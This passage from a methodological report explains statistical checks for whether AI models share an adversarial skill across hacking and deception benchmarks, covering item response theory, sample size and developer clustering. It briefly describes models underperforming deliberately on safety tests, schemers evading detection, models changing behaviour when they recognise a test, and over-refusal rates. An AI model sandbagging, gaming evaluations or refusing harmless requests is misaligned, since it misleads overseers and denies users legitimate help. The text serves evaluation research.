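| Higher | 9 of 10 succeed | 7 of 10 succeed |

The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the bands into a single odds ratio. For each band, we multiply the first group's successes by the second group's failures and divide by the number of models in the band. This gives 6 × 7 / 20 = 2.10 and 9 × 3 / 20 = 1.35, a total of 3.45. Doing the same with the first group's failures and the second group's successes gives 4 × 3 / 20 = 0.60 and 1 × 7 / 20 = 0.35, a total of 0.95. The odds ratio is 3.45 / 0.95 ≈ 3.6, so at equal general ability, the models that were surprisingly good against a guard have about 3.6 times the odds of misleading a player.

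These results on a single item would not be statistically significant, even with 40 models. The analyst should test all the high-demand deception items together and check that the matched items show no similar difference. If the positive-shift group also does better on items without an opponent, the cause is something other than adversarial skill.

Differences between model families are common even on ordinary benchmarks. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for items that favoured particular families after adjusting for several abilities at once. They then rescored the models on the half of the items with the smallest family differences. Overall rankings barely changed, but on four of the five benchmarks, 31–47% of cross-family pairs scoring within one point of each other swapped places. Random sets with the same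 number of items reversed only 11–25% of such pairs.

None of those benchmarks tested hacking or deception, and no family gained consistently across them. One developer's success on a few adversarial items would therefore be weak evidence of a shared skill. The evidence would be stronger if the same models exceeded expectations in both domains, and only on the items with an opponent.

### Item-level studies of safety benchmarks

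Searches up to December 2026 found no published study that applied these methods to items rated for adversarial demand. The largest related study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), collected responses from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark separately. It then ran a factor analysis on the ability estimates for the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

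The study labels the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01). The benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and avoid falsehoods. They don't test how well a model can hack or deceive, so the study provides no evidence about an adversarial-reasoning factor. It shows that a general factor can be much weaker in safety benchmarks than in capability tests.

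The third factor also illustrates how scoring can create an apparent trait. Its two defining benchmarks are AdvBench, a set of directly harmful requests, and Health-ORSC, which concerns health. They are the only two of the eight scored by string matching, which looks for set phrases in the answer. One might expect AdvBench to group with HarmBench, which also tests refusals of harmful requests but is scored by a language model. The factor may therefore partly reflect how often models use certain phrases. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that they can't clearly tell from their data whether there are two or three dimensions.

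In October 2026, Stewart, Botter and colleagues analysed HarmBench on its own in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, using 398 items and 81 AI models. They fitted statistical models with different numbers of abilities and used log-loss to measure how well each predicted held-out responses. Lower log-loss is better, and assigning 50% probability to every outcome gives 0.69.

| Model of the responses | Log-loss |
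|---|---|
| One ability, two parameters per item | 0.470 |
| One ability, with an allowance for guessing | 0.322 |
| Three abilities: direct, contextual and copyright requests | 0.258 |
| Seven abilities, one per type of harm | 0.255 |

Comparing 0.470 with 0.258 exaggerates the case for several abilities. A simpler Rasch model with one ability scored 0.330, so the two-parameter version probably fitted badly for technical reasons. Three abilities improve on the best single-ability model by 0.064. Much of that gain seems to come from the copyright items, which depend partly on whether a model has memorised a text. When Stewart and colleagues removed those items, separating direct from contextual requests reduced log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278.

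Stewart and colleagues also tested for differential item functioning between OpenAI and Anthropic models. Matching the models on a single refusal score produced 13 flagged items, but matching them separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests left only one. An analyst who matches models too broadly could therefore mistake an ordinary difference, such as one in agentic skill, for an adversarial one. They acknowledge that matching too narrowly can hide a real difference, because the matching score is based on the same items being tested.

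*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests, by contrast, that one ability may be enough to explain language models' results because they all learned by predicting internet text. It checked this assumption on five MMLU subjects. This is plausible for knowledge tests, but refusals depend heavily on later training, and bluffing may too.

### Answer patterns that look like skills

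The November 2026 study by Luo and colleagues gives the clearest warning about interpreting differences between items. They placed models and items on a map on which a model is more likely to answer nearby items correctly than its overall ability would suggest. On some tasks, the items formed two clusters that corresponded to their correct answers.

One of these tasks was Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth. The model BgGPT solved all 122 puzzles whose correct answer was "yes" and none of the 128 whose correct answer was "no". Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. BgGPT probably answered "yes" every time and Hebrew-Gemma "no", but a factor analysis might treat these results as two different abilities.

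Such habits can greatly affect rankings. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of the correct answer from each model's score, the Phi model from the start of this section fell from 396th to 814th place and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th. They caution against assuming the adjusted ranking is correct. In a separate experiment, a similar adjustment made rankings agree less well with those from an alternative scoring method.

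A tendency to answer yes could also produce an adversarial factor. If the right answer on most hacking and deception items were "yes, there is a weakness" or "yes, the player is lying", a model inclined to say yes would do well on both. Matched pairs should therefore use the same answer format, scoring method and balance of correct answers.

### Too few models for so many items

Human exams usually have far more test-takers than questions, but the reverse is true of AI evaluations. The one-ability model of HarmBench had 877 unknowns to estimate, two for each item and one for each AI model, and the ten-ability version had 8,770. In a study of 30 AI models, the estimates of each item's difficulty and loadings would depend on just 30 results.

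Estimates from so few models are unstable. If an item perfectly separates the stronger models from the weaker ones, the best-fitting estimate of its discrimination is infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used regularisation, which pulls extreme estimates towards typical values. To test it, they picked the 25 most discriminating items using half the models and re-estimated their discrimination using the other half. On AdvBench, these items kept 28% of their discrimination without regularisation and 68% with it. On HarmBench, the figures were 38% and 76%.

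Loadings are also less stable than difficulties. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compared translations of the same maths problems in 11 languages, using about 100 models. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between languages was 0.53 on which problems were hardest but only 0.19 on which discriminated best. This is discouraging here because the adversarial-reasoning hypothesis is about loadings.

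Analysts can use demand ratings to avoid estimating a separate adversarial loading for each item. They can set the loading to zero for all matched items, then estimate one shared loading for the security items with an opponent and another for the deception items. A study with 200 items would then have two adversarial loadings to estimate instead of 200.

The form of regularisation also matters. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a form that allows only positive discriminations, which makes sense for a single ability. Applied to adversarial loadings, it would assume the conclusion by forcing hacking and deception items to load positively on the same factor. Shrinking these loadings towards zero while allowing negative values is safer, but could hide a weak adversarial skill.

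### Contaminated items and missing data

A model trained on an item's solution can solve it without the skill the item is supposed to test. Capture-the-flag challenges are especially vulnerable to this contamination, because competitors often publish their solutions. Contamination could also invalidate a matched pair if the version with an opponent is a famous challenge and the other version is new. Golinelli and colleagues avoided contamination by writing their own challenges, keeping them private until the tests were over and generating a new flag for every run. *GENSTRAT* can generate a new game whenever an old one becomes familiar.

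Deliberate underperformance also distorts item results, but item-level data can help expose it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be as cautious as possible on some or all HarmBench items. They then looked for response patterns that were improbable given a model's overall ability, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the method caught 90% of runs in which a model changed its behaviour in one category of harm, but only 35% of those in which it changed its behaviour on every item. Adding a comparison with the model's earlier ability estimate raised detection to at least 94%. These models were following a simple prompt, and a model skilled at scheming might be much harder to catch.

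The most basic obstacle is that testers rarely publish results for individual items. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) notes that task-level analysis requires a record of which tasks each agent solved, but most published hacking and deception scores are totals, which don't show this. Testers have good reasons to keep dangerous tasks private, but they could publish a table of successes and failures, with a code number and demand ratings for each task, without revealing the tasks themselves.

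## Checking whether a leftover factor is real and adversarial

If hacking and deception scores still correlate after an analyst controls for general capability, the remaining correlation might be due to chance. It might also come from something more ordinary than adversarial skill, such as persistence on long tasks.

### How many models the analysis needs

NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, an online tool from an Indian veterinary research institute, gives the number of observations needed to detect a partial correlation:

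n = ((z₁ + z₂) / z(r))² + 3 + k

Here r is the partial correlation to detect and k is the number of controls. For a 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation (80% power), z₂ is 0.84. Fisher's transformation, z(r) = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), turns a correlation into a quantity with a roughly normal distribution, whose variance is 1/(n − 3 − k) according to *The POWER Procedure* in the manual for SAS, a statistics package.

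For the partial correlation of 0.18 in the regression example, z(r) is 0.182. Dividing 2.80 by 0.182 gives 15.4, the square of which is 237. With one control, the analyst needs 241 models. Smaller studies can detect only much larger correlations:

| Independent models | Smallest partial correlation detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.28 |
| 240 | 0.18 |

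A small study that finds a significant correlation will probably overstate it. With 20 models, a partial correlation must reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant. If the true value is 0.18, about one study in nine will get a significant result, and nearly all of those results will be at least two and a half times the true value.

Most existing studies compare only a small number of models. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* cites advice to use at least ten models when comparing benchmarks. It used fifteen, which gave a standard error of about 0.27 for correlations near zero and is enough to distinguish strong agreement from none. *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the July 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks, had only about a 35% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4.

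Lengthening the tests reduces noise in the scores and is easier than adding models. If the hacking and deception scores in the example each have a reliability of 0.9, removing all the noise would raise the partial correlation from 0.18 to 0.26. The analyst would then need about 120 models to detect it instead of 240.

### Related models count for less

The formula assumes that the models are independent. If they come in families, the effective number of models is smaller, and the reduction depends on how much of the variance lies between families. For a partial correlation, the relevant variance is in the residuals. Removing general capability also removes some of what related models have in common.

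As a rough guide, the developer accounted for 34% of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks and 57% of the variation in resisting jailbreaks in the audit, after adjusting for capability. If hacking and deception residuals had these shares, and each developer contributed six models, the divisor would be 1 + 5 × 0.34 × 0.57 = 1.97. Thirty models would then count as only about 15 independent models, enough to detect a partial correlation of 0.69 or more. Detecting a correlation of 0.18 would take about 470 models. However, the audit's figures are for willingness, and skill may differ less between developers.

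Some published figures on relatedness look even worse, but they are too pessimistic for this purpose. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that 17 vision-language models carried as much information as fewer than three independent voters, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models used as judges were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones. Models tend to fail the same questions partly because some questions are hard for all of them, and this shared difficulty doesn't affect a correlation across models. The more relevant result in *Hidden Clones* is that accuracy on individual questions correlated at 0.67 between models in the same family and 0.53 between models from different families.

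Developer labels can also fail to show that two models are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* describes a Google model and a Writer model that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two. An analyst should therefore check for suspiciously similar answers before treating models from different developers as independent.

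### Resampling by developer

A confidence interval should reflect the number of developers as well as the number of models. One way to achieve this is to resample whole developers:

1. Draw developers at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original study. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every model from each developer drawn, and repeat the whole analysis, including the regression on general capability.
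3. Do this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

With nine developers there are only 24,310 distinct combinations, so a computer can go through all of them, as the audit's did.

Resampling developers instead of individual models can change a conclusion. In the audit, the harmful-task benchmark AgentHarm was more closely related to resisting jailbreaks than to avoiding blackmail and leaks, with a difference of 0.59 between the two partial correlations. Resampling individual models gave an interval of 0.07 to 1.10 for this difference, which excludes zero, but resampling developers gave 0.00 to 1.10.

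Even these intervals may be too narrow. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, found that standard tests on grouped data give too many false positives when there are only 5 to 30 groups. In their simulations, a form of resampling that also recalculates the standard error each time reduced a false-positive rate of 10% to the intended 5%. Few studies of frontier models will have more than 30 developers. Repeating the analysis with each developer left out in turn would also show whether the whole result comes from one company.

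### New models and repeated tests

Analysts make many choices, such as which benchmarks go into the general score and whether to use logits or ranks, and they may unintentionally settle on the ones that give the most interesting answer. To guard against this, they can fix every choice using one set of models and then repeat the analysis on models from other developers. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) used this kind of split for a different purpose, calibrating its test on nine models and checking it on five from other families.

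The audit's correlation of −0.64 with seven models became 0.02 with 18, which best shows the risk of skipping this step. Its partial correlation between R-Judge, a test of recognising unsafe behaviour, and avoiding blackmail and leaks also shrank, from 0.41 with 18 models to 0.23 with 25. The researchers then stopped pursuing it, as they had decided to do if it fell below 0.30.

The analyst can also use new models to test whether a factor improves prediction, by predicting their deception scores from general capability alone, then adding their hacking scores and checking whether the errors shrink. With a partial correlation of 0.18, the typical error would shrink by less than 2%, so a factor that small would be of little use in forecasting even if it were real.

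Testing many pairs of benchmarks also raises the chance of a false positive. Three hacking tests and three deception tests give nine partial correlations. If all the true values are zero and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. Holm's method corrects for this. The analyst compares the smallest of the nine p-values with 0.05/9 = 0.0056, the next smallest with 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

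The audit has nine partial correlations. The smallest p-value, 0.0005 for AgentHarm and jailbreaks, easily passes a correction for multiple tests, but the next smallest, 0.11, fails. However, the 0.0005 treats models as independent. A rough equivalent based on developers was 0.018, which would not pass. The audit does not claim that any result survives correction, because some tests were added after the results of others had been seen.

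Correcting for multiple tests also increases the number of models needed. Requiring p < 0.0056 raises the number needed to detect a correlation of 0.18 from about 240 to about 400. Naming one main test in advance is usually better, such as the partial correlation between the average score on all the hacking evaluations and the average score on all the deception evaluations.

### Rival explanations

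If the correlation survives these checks, hacking and deception tests probably do share something beyond the general score. The analyst can test whether a particular skill or habit explains it by measuring that trait separately and adding it to the regression. Suppose that after removing general capability, hacking and deception correlate at 0.30, and coding correlates at 0.50 with hacking and 0.40 with deception. The partial-correlation formula then gives (0.30 − 0.50 × 0.40) / √(0.75 × 0.84) = 0.13, so coding would account for more than half of the 0.30 correlation.

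Coding skill is an obvious candidate for explaining the leftover factor, because hacking depends on it and so do deception tests in which a model hides a flaw in a program or edits a log. Scores on ordinary programming tasks with no security content can be used to control for it. A deception test that takes place entirely in conversation is an even better check, since coding skill can hardly help there.

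Both kinds of test can also reward persistence. A cyber range takes dozens of steps, and a game of bluffing may last many turns. If persistence explains the correlation, hacking and deception scores should correlate much more strongly on long tasks than on short ones, so testers need tasks of both lengths. They can also record how often a model gives up with budget remaining.

For tool use, the simplest measurement is the share of a model's tool calls that are valid on harmless tasks. In the audit, the share of usable outputs on InjecAgent, which tests resistance to hidden instructions, ranged from 39% to 100% across 22 models and correlated at 0.55 with capability. A model that often gets the format wrong will do badly at any agentic test, whether or not there is an opponent. General tests of tool use also have problems. In the audit's pilot, one popular benchmark mostly rewarded strict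 syntax.

Refusals may still affect the scores after the screening described earlier. Tests of over-refusal, which use harmless requests that look dangerous, can detect this. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so over-refusal is a reasonable measure of general caution. In the audit, Claude 3 Haiku refused 60% of these harmless requests and o3-mini 30%, while no other model refused more than 15%. If the models with surprisingly high hacking and deception scores are simply the least cautious ones, controlling for over-refusal should remove the correlation.

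A developer's training priorities can produce a shared component without any shared skill, as Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component suggests. The partial correlation between hacking and scheming scores among models from the same developer can test for this, unless the developer introduced the training that affects each score in the same update. Only a controlled training experiment could then separate the effect of training priorities from a shared skill.

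Finally, a model that recognises a test might try harder, or hold back, on both hacking and deception. The right control is the change in its score between artificial and realistic versions of the same tasks, rather than its ability to detect tests.

Adding all six measurements at once is rarely practical. NIVEDI notes that each control directly requires only one extra observation, but in a small study even this matters. With 20 models, going from one control to seven raises the smallest detectable partial correlation from 0.60 to 0.71. The controls are also noisy, so they remove only part of what they should. It is often better to choose tests whose pattern of correlations would differ under each explanation.

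### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

Psychologists have a standard design for this. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that every test score reflects both the trait it is meant to measure and the method of measuring it. An analyst with one test per trait can't separate the two. They proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, which should meet four conditions:

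1. Different methods of measuring the same trait agree substantially.
2. They agree more than tests that share neither trait nor method.
3. They agree more than tests of different traits that share a method.
4. The traits are related in the same way whichever method is used.

One of their examples closely resembles the problem here. A 1957 study looked for a general attitude towards authority by measuring people's attitudes to their fathers and their bosses. In interviews, the two attitudes correlated at 0.64, which on its own would have looked like good evidence. But on a checklist they correlated at only 0.23. When one attitude was measured by interview and the other by checklist, the correlations were 0.08 and 0.19, so most of the 0.64 evidently came from measuring both attitudes by interview.

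In another example, from 1936 data, three tests designed to measure "social intelligence" correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31. They correlated at 0.29 to 0.40 with tests of mental alertness that used different methods. The data showed no sign of a social intelligence separate from general ability.

Shared methods also matter for language models. Desai and colleagues tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and, after excluding eight unsuitable ones, asked what made two benchmarks rank models similarly. Sharing a format, such as multiple choice or free answers scored by a language model, predicted similarity about twice as strongly as sharing a subject (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they grouped formats only by whether a language model did the scoring, the effect of subject disappeared. They did not remove general capability first, and they excluded tasks with more than one turn,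 so the size of the effect may differ for agentic tests.

The methods need to be really different. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a matrix of this kind to compare models' answers on two personality questionnaires. Both rely on self-description, which, according to the title, did not match behaviour well.

### A matrix for hacking and deception

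To apply the design here, a tester could measure hacking, deception and ordinary software engineering, each by written questions and by agentic tasks:

| Skill | Questions | Agentic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Which of these inputs would break the program? | Capture-the-flag challenges |
| Deception | Which of these clues would mislead the player? | Playing the saboteur in a hidden-role game |
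| Engineering | Which of these changes would fix the bug? | Adding a feature to a large program |

The next table gives invented correlations between the six sets of residuals left after removing general capability. We would expect the numbers below the diagonal if hacking and deception share an adversarial skill and format has no effect. We would expect those above it if there is no adversarial skill but tests with the same format have something in common.

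| | Hacking questions | Deception questions | Engineering questions | Hacking tasks | Deception tasks | Engineering tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking questions | – | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Deception questions | 0.25 | – | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Engineering questions | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Hacking tasks | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | – | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Deception tasks | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | – | 0.25 |
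| Engineering tasks | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | – |

Hacking tasks and deception tasks correlate at 0.25 in both halves. An analyst with only those two tests, which is the most likely situation, could not tell whether the correlation comes from an adversarial skill or from the shared format. Comparing tests with different formats can distinguish the two explanations. Hacking questions and deception tasks correlate at 0.25 if there is an adversarial skill, and at zero if only format matters. Engineering tasks provide a second check, because they correlate with hacking tasks only if format matters.

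Both explanations could be true. Hacking and deception would then correlate at about 0.50 within a format and 0.25 across formats, and the difference would show the effect of format.

The 0.50 correlations also matter because if hacking questions and hacking tasks did not agree beyond general capability, there would be no hacking-specific skill for deception to share, or at least none that both formats can measure. Scoring is also part of the format. It is better to score a deception game by whether the other player chose the wrong room than by a language model's opinion of how deceptive the messages were, particularly if a language model also scores the hacking tests.

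This design still needs about 125 independent models to distinguish a single correlation of 0.25 from zero, although averaging the two pairs that cross formats helps somewhat. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern version that corrects for measurement error and formally tests each of Campbell and Fiske's conditions, demonstrated on data from 18,047 people. For a few dozen language models, the original method is more realistic, with confidence intervals computed by resampling developers.

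### Adding a comparison domain

Many analysts will not have a full matrix, but they can run a simpler check by adding one comparison domain that resembles hacking in every way except that it has no opponent. Long engineering tasks, such as moving a large program to another language, are a good choice. They should take about as many steps as the hacking tasks and use the same tools and budget. The general capability score should not include them.

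The analyst then compares how strongly the hacking residuals correlate with the deception residuals and with the residuals from long engineering tasks. If the two correlations are equally strong, the leftover factor is not specifically adversarial. It is more likely to be something that all three kinds of task require, such as keeping to a plan for hours.

Hacking could still happen to correlate equally with engineering and deception for different reasons, sharing coding with engineering and a separate adversarial skill with deception. The correlation between deception and engineering helps to settle this. If all three correlations are around 0.30, one broad skill explains them. If deception and engineering are uncorrelated, hacking must share different things with each, and an adversarial skill remains possible.

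The analyst should test the difference between the two correlations directly. Analysts often wrongly conclude that two correlations differ because only one is significant. Suppose that with 50 independent models, hacking residuals correlate at 0.30 with deception and 0.05 with engineering, while deception and engineering correlate at 0.20. The 95% interval for the difference of 0.25 runs from about −0.10 to 0.60. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size would require about 190 models.

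Desai and colleagues used a similar comparison to check whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average difference in correlation was 0.15, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.23 from resampling model families. The same calculation could show whether a deception benchmark correlates more strongly with hacking benchmarks or with ordinary agentic ones.

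Adding a cooperative domain, such as playing the guide in the hidden-role game, would help because engineering tasks can't show whether the shared skill is just predicting what someone else will think.

### Conclusions that each pattern allows

The table assumes that the hacking and deception scores measure skill, and that the analyst has corrected for noise in the general capability score.

| Pattern in the residuals | Conclusion |
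|---|---|
| The interval for hacking and deception includes both zero and large values | None, until there are more models or more reliable tests |
| The interval is narrow and close to zero | Any shared skill beyond general capability is small among these models |
| The correlation appears between developers but not within them | Developers' training priorities are the likeliest cause |
| It appears only when both tests have the same format | The format explains it |
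| It disappears after controlling for coding, persistence, tool use, caution or reactions to being tested | That skill or habit is enough to explain it |
| Hacking, deception and long engineering tasks all correlate about equally | They share a broad skill that is not adversarial |
| Hacking and deception correlate with each other and equally with cooperative games | The shared skill is probably predicting other agents |
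| Hacking and deception correlate across formats and within developers, clearly more than either does with engineering or cooperative tasks, and the result holds for new models | An adversarial-reasoning factor is the best available explanation |
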